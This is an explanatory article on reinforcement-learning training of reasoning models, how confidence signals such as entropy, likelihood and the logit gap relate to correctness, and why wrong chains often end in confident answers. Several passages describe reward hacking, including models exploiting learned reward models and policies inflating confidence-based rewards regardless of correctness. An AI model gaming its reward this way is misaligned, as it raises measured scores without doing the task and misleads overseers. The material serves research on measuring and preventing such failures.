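# Overconfidence and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for reasoning: when entropy and likelihood fail to reveal wrong answers

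## How reasoning models are trained, and what calibration means

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the model's parameters are updated to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model also assigns a probability to everything it writes, and researchers treat numbers derived from these probabilities as measures of its confidence. They use these numbers to pick out answers that are probably wrong, and some use them as the reward in training. Both practices assume that a confident answer is more likely to be correct, but training can weaken or break that link.

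### The policy and its rollouts

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, treat the language model as the policy, the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy.

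A reasoning model's rollout is a chain of reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, followed by a final answer. In the training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. DeepSeek scored the answer and the format but placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

### One training step

The standard way to train these models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores each response with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a deterministic program that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

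DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. According to its published settings, the policy produced 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions in every training step, or 512 in all. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's answer, written in a fixed format such as a box, with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler tested the code on prepared cases. A separate reward for following the required format had the same weight as the reward for correctness.

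The raw reward then becomes an advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than the policy usually does on that question. The algorithm that DeepSeek used for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still did the scoring. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

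Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer, and leave the format reward aside. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage climbs to +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. (The division by the standard deviation has a cost: Bereket and Leskovec trace a bias in the training signal to it.)

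Finally, the update changes the parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The algorithm clips the ratio between a rollout's new and old probability to limit how far one batch can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Older algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train an extra network to predict how well a response should score. GRPO saves memory by omitting that network, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often runs with far more samples per prompt.

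GRPO with a single reward per answer also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a chain of reasoning contains a false step but still reaches the right answer, the update raises the probability of the false step along with the rest. Even so, the method works very well by the measure it optimises. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

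### Reward hacking

Developers want a model that solves problems correctly, and they use a checker's verdict as a proxy for that. The proxy is imperfect even in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the checker as a noisy channel with separate error rates for rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones. Training pushes the policy toward whatever answers the checker accepts, including incorrect ones.

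Reward hacking means raising the measured reward, or proxy, without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) subtracts an action's true reward from its proxy reward and treats hacking as possible where the proxy reward is far higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares whole policies instead. It defines a proxy as hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward.

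Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it ranks a robot that cleans just the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms, while the owner would rank them the other way round. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing. Small omissions can therefore be safe, but the paper proves that when all policies that act with some randomness are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant.

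Almost every reward is hackable by that standard, so knowing that a reward is hackable does little to predict whether a given training run will go wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy's range of behaviour guarantees some improvement in the true reward, and that a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

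DeepSeek used rule-based rewards instead of learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit the learned ones during large-scale training. It still needed learned reward models for general helpfulness, so it used the preference-based reward only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of training.

### Why researchers turn to confidence

A checker needs something to check against, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Competition problems come with both, but open research questions have neither. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes a key limitation of existing RLVR methods, which is that rule-based rewards fail to scale to complex tasks. People can grade answers to hard questions, but only slowly, and fewer people can do it as the questions get harder.

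The model's own probabilities take very little extra computation by comparison, because the model computes them anyway. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual confidence signals by whether they come from token probabilities, a confidence that the model writes out, or agreement among several rollouts. The idea of relying on such signals is older than reasoning models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a diagnostic network that should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

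### Calibration and discrimination

That hand-over works only if the confidence number is informative. Guo and colleagues call a network calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of its answers with confidence p is correct. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Discrimination means that right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, so it depends only on their order and not on the scale. Ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, show that a signal can have either property without the other.

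| Answer | Outcome | Constant signal | Inflated signal | Two-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
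| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of calibration. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

With ten bins of equal width, the constant signal puts every answer in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. The inflated signal puts them all in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.961 and accuracy is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.361. The two-level signal also has an ECE of 0, because four of the five answers at 0.8 are right, as are two of the five at 0.4. Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

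The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties (Prati and Johari, 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*). Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The constant signal ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. The inflated signal orders 23 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.96; its only error is ranking answer 7, a wrong answer, above answer 6, a right one. The two-level signal gets 17 of 24 points, for an AUROC of 0.71.

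So the perfectly calibrated constant is useless for finding errors, while the inflated signal finds nearly all of them but overstates the chance of success by 36 percentage points. Rescaling can't fix the constant, because every answer would still get the same score. The inflated signal is easier to fix, because rescaling its scores without changing their order doesn't affect its AUROC. Guo and colleagues found that a rescaling with one adjustable parameter was often enough to calibrate an image classifier. But fitting that parameter requires a set of checked answers, which are scarce for hard questions.

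Real measurements show the same split between AUROC and ECE. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with RLVR on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63% of the test questions correctly. The average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations, had a better ECE of 0.10 but a worse AUROC of only 0.55.

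### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The constant signal scores 0.24, the inflated signal 0.352 and the two-level signal 0.20. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows how the score splits into a calibration term and a refinement term. The refinement term is smaller when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The constant and two-level signals both have a calibration term of zero, so the two-level signal scores lower because its refinement term is smaller.

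A Brier score means little without the base rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that always reporting the overall share of correct answers, q, as the confidence gives a Brier score of q(1 − q). For the HotpotQA model, a constant confidence of 0.63 would score about 0.23. The probe scored 0.24, so despite its respectable ECE, it did no better than a constant.

What makes the Brier score suitable as a training target is that it is a proper scoring rule: the expected penalty is lowest when the reported confidence equals the true probability. Suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q. The expected penalty is

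p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first vanishes only at q = p, so reporting a confidence above or below p raises the expected penalty. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) calls a rule strictly proper if the minimum is unique, as it is here. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Misclassification error is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half the report falls. An answer with a 60% chance of being right incurs the same expected penalty at 0.51 as at 0.99. ECE gives no comparable incentive to report p, because reporting the overall accuracy every time brings it to zero.

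### Overconfidence and its two sources

Overconfidence means confidence that exceeds accuracy. The inflated signal is overconfident, so a person who accepts every answer with confidence above 0.9 will accept all four of its errors. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a model that reports 95 percent confidence but is right half the time, which gives users no cue to seek a second opinion. ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Ma and colleagues add positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

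Overconfidence in neural networks predates reasoning models. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small network of an older design but much worse calibrated. They suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

Reinforcement learning can produce confident errors as a side effect of rewarding correctness. The binary reward depends only on whether the answer is right. As Damani and colleagues observe, a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an abstention gets the same reward as a mistake. Each update also shifts probability toward the rollouts that the checker accepted, and the resulting certainty can carry over to questions that the model gets wrong. Even without reward hacking,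 a model's confidence may stop indicating whether its answers are right while its accuracy improves as intended.

Rewarding confidence can also directly cause confident errors. Where no checker exists, some researchers train on intrinsic rewards, which they compute from the policy's own outputs or probabilities. Confidence is then a proxy for correctness, and this setup closely fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The proxy looks reasonable as long as the base policy's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. But the policy can increase its reward by becoming more confident in an answer whether the answer is right or wrong, and no outside check penalizes the wrong ones.

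## What entropy, likelihood and the logit gap measure

To get its next-token probabilities, a language model first computes a score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits:

p(v) = exp z(v) / Σᵤ exp z(u)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The distribution at position t, written pₜ, depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. Most confidence signals reduce these distributions to one number per response. Agreement and answer entropy instead compare several responses to the same question. Stated confidence comes from the text the model writes, and a probe uses the model's internal activations.

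### Token entropy and self-certainty

Token entropy measures how widely a next-token distribution spreads its probability:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of ln V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. A whole response is usually scored by its average entropy per token, but averages over shorter stretches can show how uncertainty changes within it. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) averaged entropy over each step of reasoning on AIME 2025. In correct solutions, entropy settled midway and then fell towards zero, while in incorrect ones it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes.

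Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measures how far the distribution lies from a uniform one. For a response of T tokens, it is

self-certainty = −(1 / TV) Σₜ Σᵥ ln(V · pₜ(v))

This is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Entropy can also be written in terms of a KL divergence, as H = ln V − KL(p ‖ U), where U is the uniform distribution. Self-certainty uses KL(U ‖ p), with the two distributions swapped. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so very improbable tokens contribute almost nothing. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, and in a vocabulary of 100,000, nearly all of them are tokens that the model would almost never produce at that position. If their probabilities all fell by a factor of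 ten, self-certainty would rise by about 2.3 nats, although the sampled text would hardly change. Kang and Zhao chose this version because it separated correct from incorrect responses best among the measures they tried.

### Sequence probability

The probability of a whole response, also called its likelihood, is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms:

ln P(y | x) = Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. Likelihood shrinks as a response gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37 and one of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004. Dividing the sum of log-probabilities by the number of tokens, T, removes this effect. The exponential of the result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.99 for both responses. Perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean. In *Detecting hallucinations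 in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this length-normalised form but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

Likelihood depends on which tokens the sampler drew, whereas entropy covers all the tokens it could have drawn. The two are closely related, because the expected value of −ln pₜ(yₜ) is Hₜ when the sampler draws from pₜ itself. Their names also overlap. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy" in a list of confidence signals that developers have used as rewards.

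The choice of tokens to average over can matter more than the choice of formula. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on RewardMATH, a benchmark that pairs one correct solution to each problem with nine incorrect ones, so a random choice is right 10% of the time. The mean probability of the final-answer tokens identified the correct solution 27.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% when the same model was asked to grade the solutions and 2.1% for perplexity over the whole solution. The perplexity result is so far below chance that the wrong solutions must have tended to have the more probable wording. Du and colleagues suggest that perplexity includes many irrelevant tokens, but noise alone would pull the result towards 10%.

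### The gap between the two leading tokens

The probability gap is p₁ − p₂, the difference between the two highest next-token probabilities. The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits. Because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, it equals the log of their ratio:

z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂)

The probability gap can't exceed 1, so it barely changes once the top token is nearly certain. If the probabilities of the top two tokens go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the probability gap rises from 0.98 to 0.9998, while the logit gap doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

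Neither gap depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other tokens, but entropy does. For example, a distribution with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03 nats. If the last 0.2 is split evenly among twenty tokens, both gaps stay the same but the entropy rises to 1.63 nats. Doubling all the logits reverses the order of the entropies, to 0.85 nats for the first distribution and 0.63 for the second, while the logit gap remains equal in the two.

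| Distribution | Top probability | Probability gap | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Long tail | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.63 |
| Three tokens, logits doubled | 0.66 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Long tail, logits doubled | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 0.63 |

In the first two rows, the top token leads the second by the same amount, and sampling picks a token outside the top two 20% of the time. The long tail has higher entropy only because twenty tokens share that 20%. The extra entropy may be related to whether the answer is right if those tokens lead to different steps, but not if they are twenty ways of phrasing the same step.

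Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, generated 4,000 artificial distributions to see how far entropy and the probability gap can diverge. Among distributions with a gap between 0.3 and 0.4, the middle 90% had entropies from 1.5 to 4.8 nats. Their training method gives tokens with a small gap a larger share of the credit when a rollout scores well. It outperformed plain GRPO, but they did not compare it with an entropy-based version, so their results don't show which measure better identifies the decisive steps.

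Doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. For the three-token distribution, the top probability rises from 0.50 to 0.66 and the logit gap doubles, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so if the logits doubled at every position, it would produce the same text with the same accuracy. Training can therefore raise a model's confidence without making its greedy answers more accurate.

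Rescaling the logits can also change which position has the higher entropy. The position with the long tail has the higher entropy before the doubling but the lower entropy after it. Rescaling the logits can therefore change the AUROC of entropy, unlike rescaling a confidence score that has already been computed.

### Agreement and answer entropy

Agreement is the share of rollouts that give the most common final answer. If 12 of 16 rollouts give 41, three give 40 and one gives 7, agreement is 0.75. Answer entropy takes account of the other answers as well:

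H(answers) = −Σₐ q(a) ln q(a)

Here q(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a. In the example, answer entropy is 0.70 nats.

Answer entropy can be high even when token entropy is close to zero. Suppose a model begins a 1,000-token solution with one of two methods, each with probability 0.5, and every later token is almost certain. If the two methods lead to different answers, answer entropy is 0.69 nats, but token entropy averages 0.0007 nats over the response. In any one rollout, the final answer has a probability close to 1 given the tokens before it, even though about half of the other rollouts end in the other answer. Conversely, a model that phrases the same solution in many ways has high token entropy but an answer entropy of zero.

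Numerical answers are simple to count. For answers in sentences, Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Their method samples ten answers to a question and uses a second language model to check whether two answers logically imply each other. If they do, they go in the same cluster. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the length-normalised probabilities of its members, rescaled so that the cluster probabilities add up to 1. A simpler version counts the answers in each cluster and works about as well.

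Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering. The models were from around 2023 and answered in single sentences, without long chains of reasoning. Clustering can also go wrong. In one case, the method treated a full date and the year alone as different answers and flagged a correct response as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and say it does not address models that are confidently wrong. If all 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, agreement is 1 and answer entropy is 0, the same values as when all 16 are correct.

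### Stated confidence and probes

Stated confidence is the model's written estimate, in words or as a number, of the probability that its answer is right. The model generates this estimate in the same way as the rest of its text, so no formula ties it to the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

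A probe takes as input a hidden state, the vector of internal activations from which the model computes its logits. In its simplest form, logistic regression, the confidence is

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Unlike the other signals, a probe of this kind learns from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained one as a baseline. It reached an AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the need for marked answers by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Such a probe can stand in for repeated sampling, but it inherits the blind spot of its target, since consistent errors also have low semantic entropy.

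### Token probabilities compared with stated confidence

Token-level signals take little compute and, unlike agreement, require only one response. They are also continuous, so they can rank answers that would tie on a coarse scale such as a rating from 1 to 5.

This second advantage was large in *TASR*, a study of retrieval by Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026). Their system answers a question by fetching up to five paragraphs, one per round. After each round, the model answers and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. To decide when the system should stop, they measured the logit gap at the first token of the answer. They converted both the gap and the rating into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from score to accuracy that never slopes downwards.

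On 100 HotpotQA questions with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit gap had a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.235 for stated confidence and 0.246 for an uninformative baseline. The stated confidence ratings carried little information because 96.5% of them were 5. The logit gap averaged 6.71 nats for correct answers and 3.96 for incorrect ones. A gap of 3.96 nats makes the top token about 52 times as probable as the second most probable token, so large gaps were common among wrong answers too.

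The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the Brier scores appear to come from the same questions used to fit the curves. That would favour the logit gap, because its many distinct values let a curve fit chance variation more closely than a near-constant rating does. Asking the model to rate its confidence before it answered lowered both the share of 5s, to 62.7%, and the quality of the answers. With that prompt, a stopping rule based on stated confidence was the best of those tested.

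Raw logit gaps were also misleading for comparing models. On open-domain questions, Gemma's gap averaged 9.50 nats, about twice the Qwen model's and more than twice Devstral's. Yet when the models were given one retrieved paragraph, Gemma's answers were the worst of the three. Its average confidence was also the lowest after calibration.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that a comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence can depend on the text that precedes the answer. The paper tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, without long reasoning. It held each answer's stated confidence fixed and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in different contexts. After a bare question, this token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced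 the answer, it reached 0.757. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only statistically clear changes. The second context is the natural one for rollouts, because the probabilities recorded during generation already come from it.

Calibration can distort the comparison in the same way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token confidence, but only the token confidence had been calibrated. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032, so much of its apparent weakness came from its scale. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was usually worse than token probabilities for models trained by reinforcement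 learning.

Token-level signals can also help choose among responses. Kang and colleagues found that, on maths problems with clear final answers, picking the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of samples. But a vote that gave more weight to responses with higher self-certainty beat the plain majority. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies self-certainty to individual reasoning steps, keeping the most certain of several candidates. In several cases, this matched or beat majority voting with similar compute.

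### What makes a signal evidence of correctness

Every token-level signal describes the next token given the text so far, including any errors the model has already made. If a solution contains the false line "7 × 8 = 54" and then adds 6, the token "60" can be almost certain because it follows from that line, even if the correct answer is 62. None of the formulas includes the true answer, so changing the answer key would not change the scores if the model's distributions stayed the same.

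An early error may still leave traces in later probabilities. Kang and colleagues give an example in which a mistake in the first step of a quadratic equation lowered self-certainty in the later steps, even though the later calculations were flawless. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that such traces can fade quickly in long factual answers. He compared Qwen3 models with a larger model, using the difference between their log-probabilities for each candidate token:

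δ = ln p_model − ln p_larger

The average of δ² is the square of δ's mean plus δ's variance. The variance depends on the larger model's probabilities, so nobody can calculate it from the smaller model alone. At the first false claim in a response, entropy and both parts of the disagreement rose together. Entropy then halved within one token, while the disagreement took three to five. Semantic entropy was also 28–34% lower on false claims that immediately followed another false claim than on the first in a run.

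Chakrabarti concludes that signals from the model's own distribution cannot detect this disagreement, but the algebra shows only that they don't determine it. They can still correlate with it, as entropy did at the first false claim. The larger model can also be wrong, so disagreement with it is not the same as error.

A signal is evidence of correctness only if, among the answers in question, those with higher confidence are right more often. Reading the signal as a probability requires the stronger assumption that it is calibrated. According to He and colleagues, all rewards based on a model's certainty rely on the first assumption, while those based on agreement rely on a similar one, that consistent answers tend to be correct. They trace the idea to older work on classifiers, which assumed that the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples. Under that assumption,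 pushing a classifier towards confident predictions can improve its boundary. The assumption does not guarantee that a language model's most probable answer to a maths problem is correct.

Whether lower entropy indicates a correct answer can differ between models, even on the same problems. Gwak and colleagues sampled five solutions to each AIME 2025 problem and kept the one with the lowest entropy. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this raised accuracy from an average of 40% to 48%. For the stronger Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 67% to 60%, although with only 30 problems, that drop is about two answers.

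## Why a wrong chain of reasoning can end in a certain answer

A reasoning model has usually stated its answer in the reasoning before it writes the final answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 54", the model will almost certainly answer 54. A chain is committed once it has settled on a result and the remaining text only restates it. From then on, the probability of the answer token measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

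### A question with two chains

Suppose a model follows a faulty chain of reasoning with probability 0.7 and a sound one with probability 0.3. Each chain ends in its own answer with probability 0.99 and in the other chain's answer with probability 0.01. Almost every rollout then has an answer-token probability of 0.99 and a logit gap of 4.6 nats, whether the answer is right or wrong. Using either value to tell right rollouts from wrong ones gives an AUROC of about 0.5, which is about chance level.

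The overall probability of an answer a to a question x is a sum over chains c:

P(a | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(a | x, c)

Agreement among rollouts estimates an answer's total probability across all chains, while the answer token's probability is conditional on the one chain the model wrote. Here the wrong answer has a total probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, so agreement of about 0.70 at least shows that the answer is uncertain. But because most rollouts still reach the wrong answer, a majority vote among 15 is right only about 5% of the time, compared with 30% for a single rollout.

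If the faulty chain has probability 0.98 instead, checking whether rollouts agree is not a reliable way to detect the error either. The wrong answer then has a total probability of 0.97, and the chance that all 16 rollouts give it is 62%, up from 0.3% with the original probabilities.

### How closely the answer follows the chain

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested the copying by giving models reasoning that no longer matched the evidence. They took questions from HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, MuSiQue, and edited the supporting paragraphs so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. After a model had reasoned from one version, the researchers swapped in the other and let the model continue from its old reasoning to an answer. Across the models tested this way, 65.6% to 87.0%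 of answers repeated the old conclusion, although the paragraphs now contradicted it.

Most of the reasoning's value lay in its last line. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line left accuracy within 2.0 percentage points of the full reasoning, while deleting only that line lowered it by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Li and colleagues also replaced the correct answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Four Qwen3 models gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, even though the prompt still contained all the evidence. So models often copy the conclusion of the reasoning, but they can also override one that doesn't fit.

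The amount of copying depends heavily on the set-up. When Li and colleagues supplied the same reasoning in a new request, with the evidence after it and the thinking mode off, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 78.0% of the HotpotQA conflicts, up from 24.0%. In two of the three models they compared, most of the improvement came from the order of the inputs. Letting the model reason again also corrected most conflicts, but telling it to verify the old reasoning did not. These tests used short factual questions with artificial conflicts. However, ordinary reasoning models also answer by continuing directly from their own reasoning, which is the set-up that produced the most copying.

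### The margin at the answer token

If the answer were still undetermined when a model reached the answer token, the model should be less certain in samples with unusual answers than in the rest. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model but writes out its steps when prompted, answered each question 64 times. A dissenting sample is one whose answer differs from the most common answer to the same question.

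The paper measures certainty by the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the best other letter. This is the logit gap whenever those two letters are the leading tokens. Bahuguna registered two predictions in advance and then tested them on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used. The predictions were that dissenting samples would have a median margin above 15 nats and that more than 60% of them would exceed 10 nats. The median turned out to be at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one against the next option, and at least 75.5% exceeded 10 nats. (An earlier version of the paper gave the median as 20.52 nats, because it left out samples for which only a lower bound on the margin was available.)

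Averaging entropy over the whole response did not help. The responses were about 602 tokens long, and the answer was only one token. In a subset of the samples, the answer token's entropy averaged 0.0536 nats, but removing that token raised the response average only from 0.2232 to 0.2237 nats. Whether a response passes a threshold on the average therefore depends more on the wording of the solution than on the answer.

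Across the whole benchmark, the margin exceeded 10 nats in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to +2.2. The margin weakly indicates which questions the model tends to get right, but there is no sign that it indicates which of several conflicting answers to a question is correct. In the two-chain example, too, both chains end with equal certainty.

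These margins are evidence that the model had committed to an answer, but they don't show when. Bahuguna observed near-certainty at the answer and inferred that the chain had settled on it earlier. The result also comes from only one small model. Bahuguna sampled responses from a second model but did not score them, because 29% had hit the token limit and the ones that finished were not a fair sample.

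### When the chain settles

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked in the chain's token probabilities for the point where the model commits to an answer. They computed entropy, the probability gap and three related measures over the first 128 tokens of each response, then over longer stretches up to 2,048 tokens. For each stretch, they trained a classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

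In what they call committed failure, errors are easier to predict from an early stretch of the response than from the full response, and the stretch that gives the best predictions marks the commitment point. In persistent uncertainty, predictions keep improving until the end of the response. By Bahuguna's count of their results, 14 of the 23 combinations of model and dataset had a commitment point, so early commitment is common but not universal.

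A peak in predictive power does not prove that the model settled at that point. The classifier used averages and maxima over each stretch, so a long run of routine calculation after one difficult step would dilute the averages even if the model could still change course. Thoria and colleagues cite more direct evidence from other researchers, who decoded a reasoning model's final answer from its internal activations well before the model wrote it.

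Another test is to cut a chain short and let the model finish it again. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives two examples from AIME 2025, in which the researchers kept the first 75% of a solution and regenerated the rest. The correct solution reached the same answer. The incorrect one continued the same faulty reasoning but could reach a different wrong answer, so following a bad method does not always lead the model to the same number.

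That difference can help identify errors. Bahuguna cites measurements on reasoning models in which correct chains reproduced their answers more often than incorrect ones in all 20 model-benchmark combinations. Among rollouts for the same problem, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The chain can therefore contain information about an error that the answer token no longer shows, but recovering it takes extra sampling.

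### Stated confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

A model can also rate its own answer after finishing, with the reasoning still in its context. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what such ratings predict. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the next phase. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". "Commitment" here means the decision to stand by an answer, which is different from a chain of reasoning settling on a result.

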